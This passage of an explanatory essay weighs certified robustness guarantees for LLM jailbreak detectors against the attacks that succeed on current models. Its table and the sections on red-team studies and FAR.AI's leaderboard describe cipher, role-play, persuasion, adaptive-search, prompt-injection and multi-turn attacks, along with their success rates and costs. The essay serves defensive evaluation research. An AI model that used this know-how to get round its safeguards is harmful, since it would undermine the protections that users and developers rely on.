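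Chen and colleagues' scoring adds more uncertainty, because their judge searched each answer for a fixed list of refusal phrases and did not assess harm. An evasive or useless answer without those phrases counts as a successful attack, so 0% robustness does not mean that the models gave harmful instructions every time. An answer that apologises and then complies counts as a refusal. So does an apology from a model that could not understand a prompt full of random tokens, which may inflate the scores of the randomised defences in particular. The scores are therefore upper bounds on how reliably the models use refusal phrases, which is not quite the same as how reliably they withhold harmful help.

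### The jailbreaks that work on current systems

Suffixes are only one kind of jailbreak. The survey *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) also lists hand-written prompts, prompts generated by another language model, requests disguised by encoding or translation, and conversations that approach the harmful subject over several turns.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks. Experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, developed most of them against deployed safeguards. Nineteen use a cipher to disguise the request and the answer. The other nine use techniques such as role-play, adversarial suffixes and prompt injection, in which the attacker presents instructions as if they came from a source the model should obey. A cipher changes nearly every token, so a certificate that covers only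 a few substitutions does not apply to those 19.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three recent Claude models and counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges found the result harmful. Adaptive searches, which revise the prompt in response to the model's answers, were the most successful attacks, and the best of them succeeded in 5.0% to 8.8% of attempts, depending on the model. A single persuasive message, without feedback or search, succeeded in 7.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 3.0% against Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Fable 5. Fixed templates succeeded least often. Adaptive and persuasive attacks together made up 94% of the successes against Opus 4.8 and 97% of those against Fable 5. These methods rewrite the request freely, so a limit of two substitutions would exclude nearly all of their prompts.

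In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. This is consistent with the red-team study's successes against Fable 5, because an attack can work on one request without working on three-quarters of a domain.

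FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks per model, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026). The random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, while the expert-guided attacks produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, describes the core techniques as mostly social engineering. A universal jailbreak has to work as a wrapper for many different requests, which normally takes far more than two tokens.

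The next table compares the main kinds of attack with two certified sets: substitutions of up to two tokens, and the additions that erase-and-check can remove.

| Attack | What changes | Two substitutions | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | About 20 tokens added at the end | Outside | Inside, if the limit is high enough |
| Role-play frame | Text added around the request | Outside | Inside only if the frame is short and the request is unchanged |
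| Persuasion | The request reworded or surrounded by arguments | Outside | Usually outside |
| Cipher or translation | Nearly every token | Outside | Outside |
| Gradual escalation | Several messages instead of one | Outside | Outside |

Domain certification covers all of these attacks, but it limits only off-topic replies.

The certificates also come from much older models than the attacks do. Chen and colleagues certified detectors built on the three open models they attacked and on GPT-4o, none of which appears in the 2026 tests. An operator could certify a newer detector in the same way, and a better detector would probably flag more of the altered copies and so have a larger radius. With masking, the average radius rose from 1.00 for Vicuna to 2.00 for GPT-4o, but it could not rise far beyond that because the limit at this noise rate and threshold is four.

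### Does a mathematical proof rule out secure guardrails?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025; final version in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, May 2026) argues that such vulnerabilities are unavoidable because, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. NIST, where Vassilev works, presents the result as a proof that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules.

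Vassilev starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its policy blocks an infinite set of prompts, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy should also block. A checker, which stands for the guardrails, accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then follows a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For a blocked prompt *x* and a number *n*, it considers the statement

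$$\text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is more than } n \text{ bits long.}$$

There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, a program could search through all pairs of blocked prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepted one, then output that prompt. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to store *n*. If the fixed code takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long. But it would output a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt, even where it is true.

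The proof shows that a checker cannot establish how complex certain prompts are. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow, because *x* in the proof is one of the prompts that the policy blocks. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, since the theorem applies to it but no prompt can evade it.

A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which can process only a limited amount of text. The set of blocked prompts is then finite, and programs of *n* bits or fewer may be able to output all of them. If so, the statement is false for every blocked prompt, and a checker misses no truth by failing to prove it. Vassilev's proof still counts this case as satisfying the theorem.

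*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) derives a more precise limit for guards that inspect a model's output. If the model can produce any finite string, a guard that makes no mistakes exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. No such algorithm exists for some policies, such as one that forbids exactly those programs that would ever perform a harmful action. Every guard for such a policy misclassifies infinitely many strings. A guard can still block every forbidden output, but only by also blocking infinitely many permitted ones.

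These errors may be rare in practice, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. The theorem also does not apply to a model with a maximum output length, because the forbidden outputs form a finite set and a guard could in principle store them all.

None of these results contradicts a local certificate. Vassilev's conclusion, even if true, is only that some prompt defeats the guardrails. A certificate of radius two for a 20-token request proves that the detector flags every one of about 480 billion specific prompts. The prompt that defeats the guardrails would have to lie outside that set, as the paraphrases and ciphers already do.

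Vassilev's practical advice, which does not depend on the proof, is to search constantly for new adversarial prompts and update the guardrails to block them. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* quotes his aim as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources." Such updates depend on developers hearing about new attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

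### Whether small certificates are worth having

The best argument for certificates is that later attacks cannot overturn them. The deterministic defences fell from at least 70% to almost zero once the attacker had full access. A valid certificate of radius two cannot fail this way, because it holds against an attacker with unlimited access and computing power. It rules out simple tricks such as replacing one incriminating word with a code word, provided each word is a single token.

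This protection matters only if attackers have a reason to stay within two substitutions, and the 2026 tests suggest that they don't. The operator of a live system sees only the altered prompt, so it cannot calculate the original's radius. Certificates for 50 benchmark prompts are evidence of a detector's quality, but they do not guarantee that it will catch the next user's request. Chen and colleagues recommend using certificates alongside red-teaming, monitoring, access controls and human oversight.

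Certificates could also make it easier to compare defences fairly, since a radius does not depend on the tester's skill or persistence. The unit of change, the threshold and the false-alarm rate must be the same, however. GPT-4o's radius of 3.84 characters with SmoothLLM, for example, can't be compared directly with its radius of 2.02 tokens with random token replacement. Certificates and attacks can also rank systems differently. With masking, Vicuna's certified radius was about half that of Llama-3-8B, but Vicuna refused 86% of the white-box attacks and Llama-3-8B only 80%. That difference is only three prompts out of 50, and the two tests examined different systems. The certificates may therefore still correctly show which model makes the better detector, but they do not show which chatbot is harder to jailbreak.

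Unlike certified radii, FAR.AI's cost estimates compare deployed products under the same attacks, and the estimate for the strongest product is more than 200 times that for the weakest. But the estimates depend on the attack toolkit, and a better one could lower them. FAR.AI says that its result for the two strongest models "is not a certificate of safety."

Certificates might also be useful if they make attacks harder, as Vassilev intends. Safeguards have already done this. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. He attributes the gains to investment in engineering, because a model's general capability was only weakly related to its resistance. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. Neither source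 attributes the improvement to certified radii.

A radius of two adds little to the attacker's effort, because it only forces them to change a third token, and a paraphrase does that in seconds. Randomised smoothing may hinder attackers more than the radius suggests, because noisy feedback slows their search. That benefit comes from the randomness and would exist without a proof. Smoothing also requires the defender to run the detector many times on every prompt.

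Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use: the share of uses that are attacks, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the smallest loss from a success. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in 20 succeeds and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $5 per use. A certificate of radius two prevents attacks that change one or two tokens of a certified request from succeeding, but if all the successful attacks are paraphrases, ciphers and long role-play prompts, the expected loss is still at least $5 per use.
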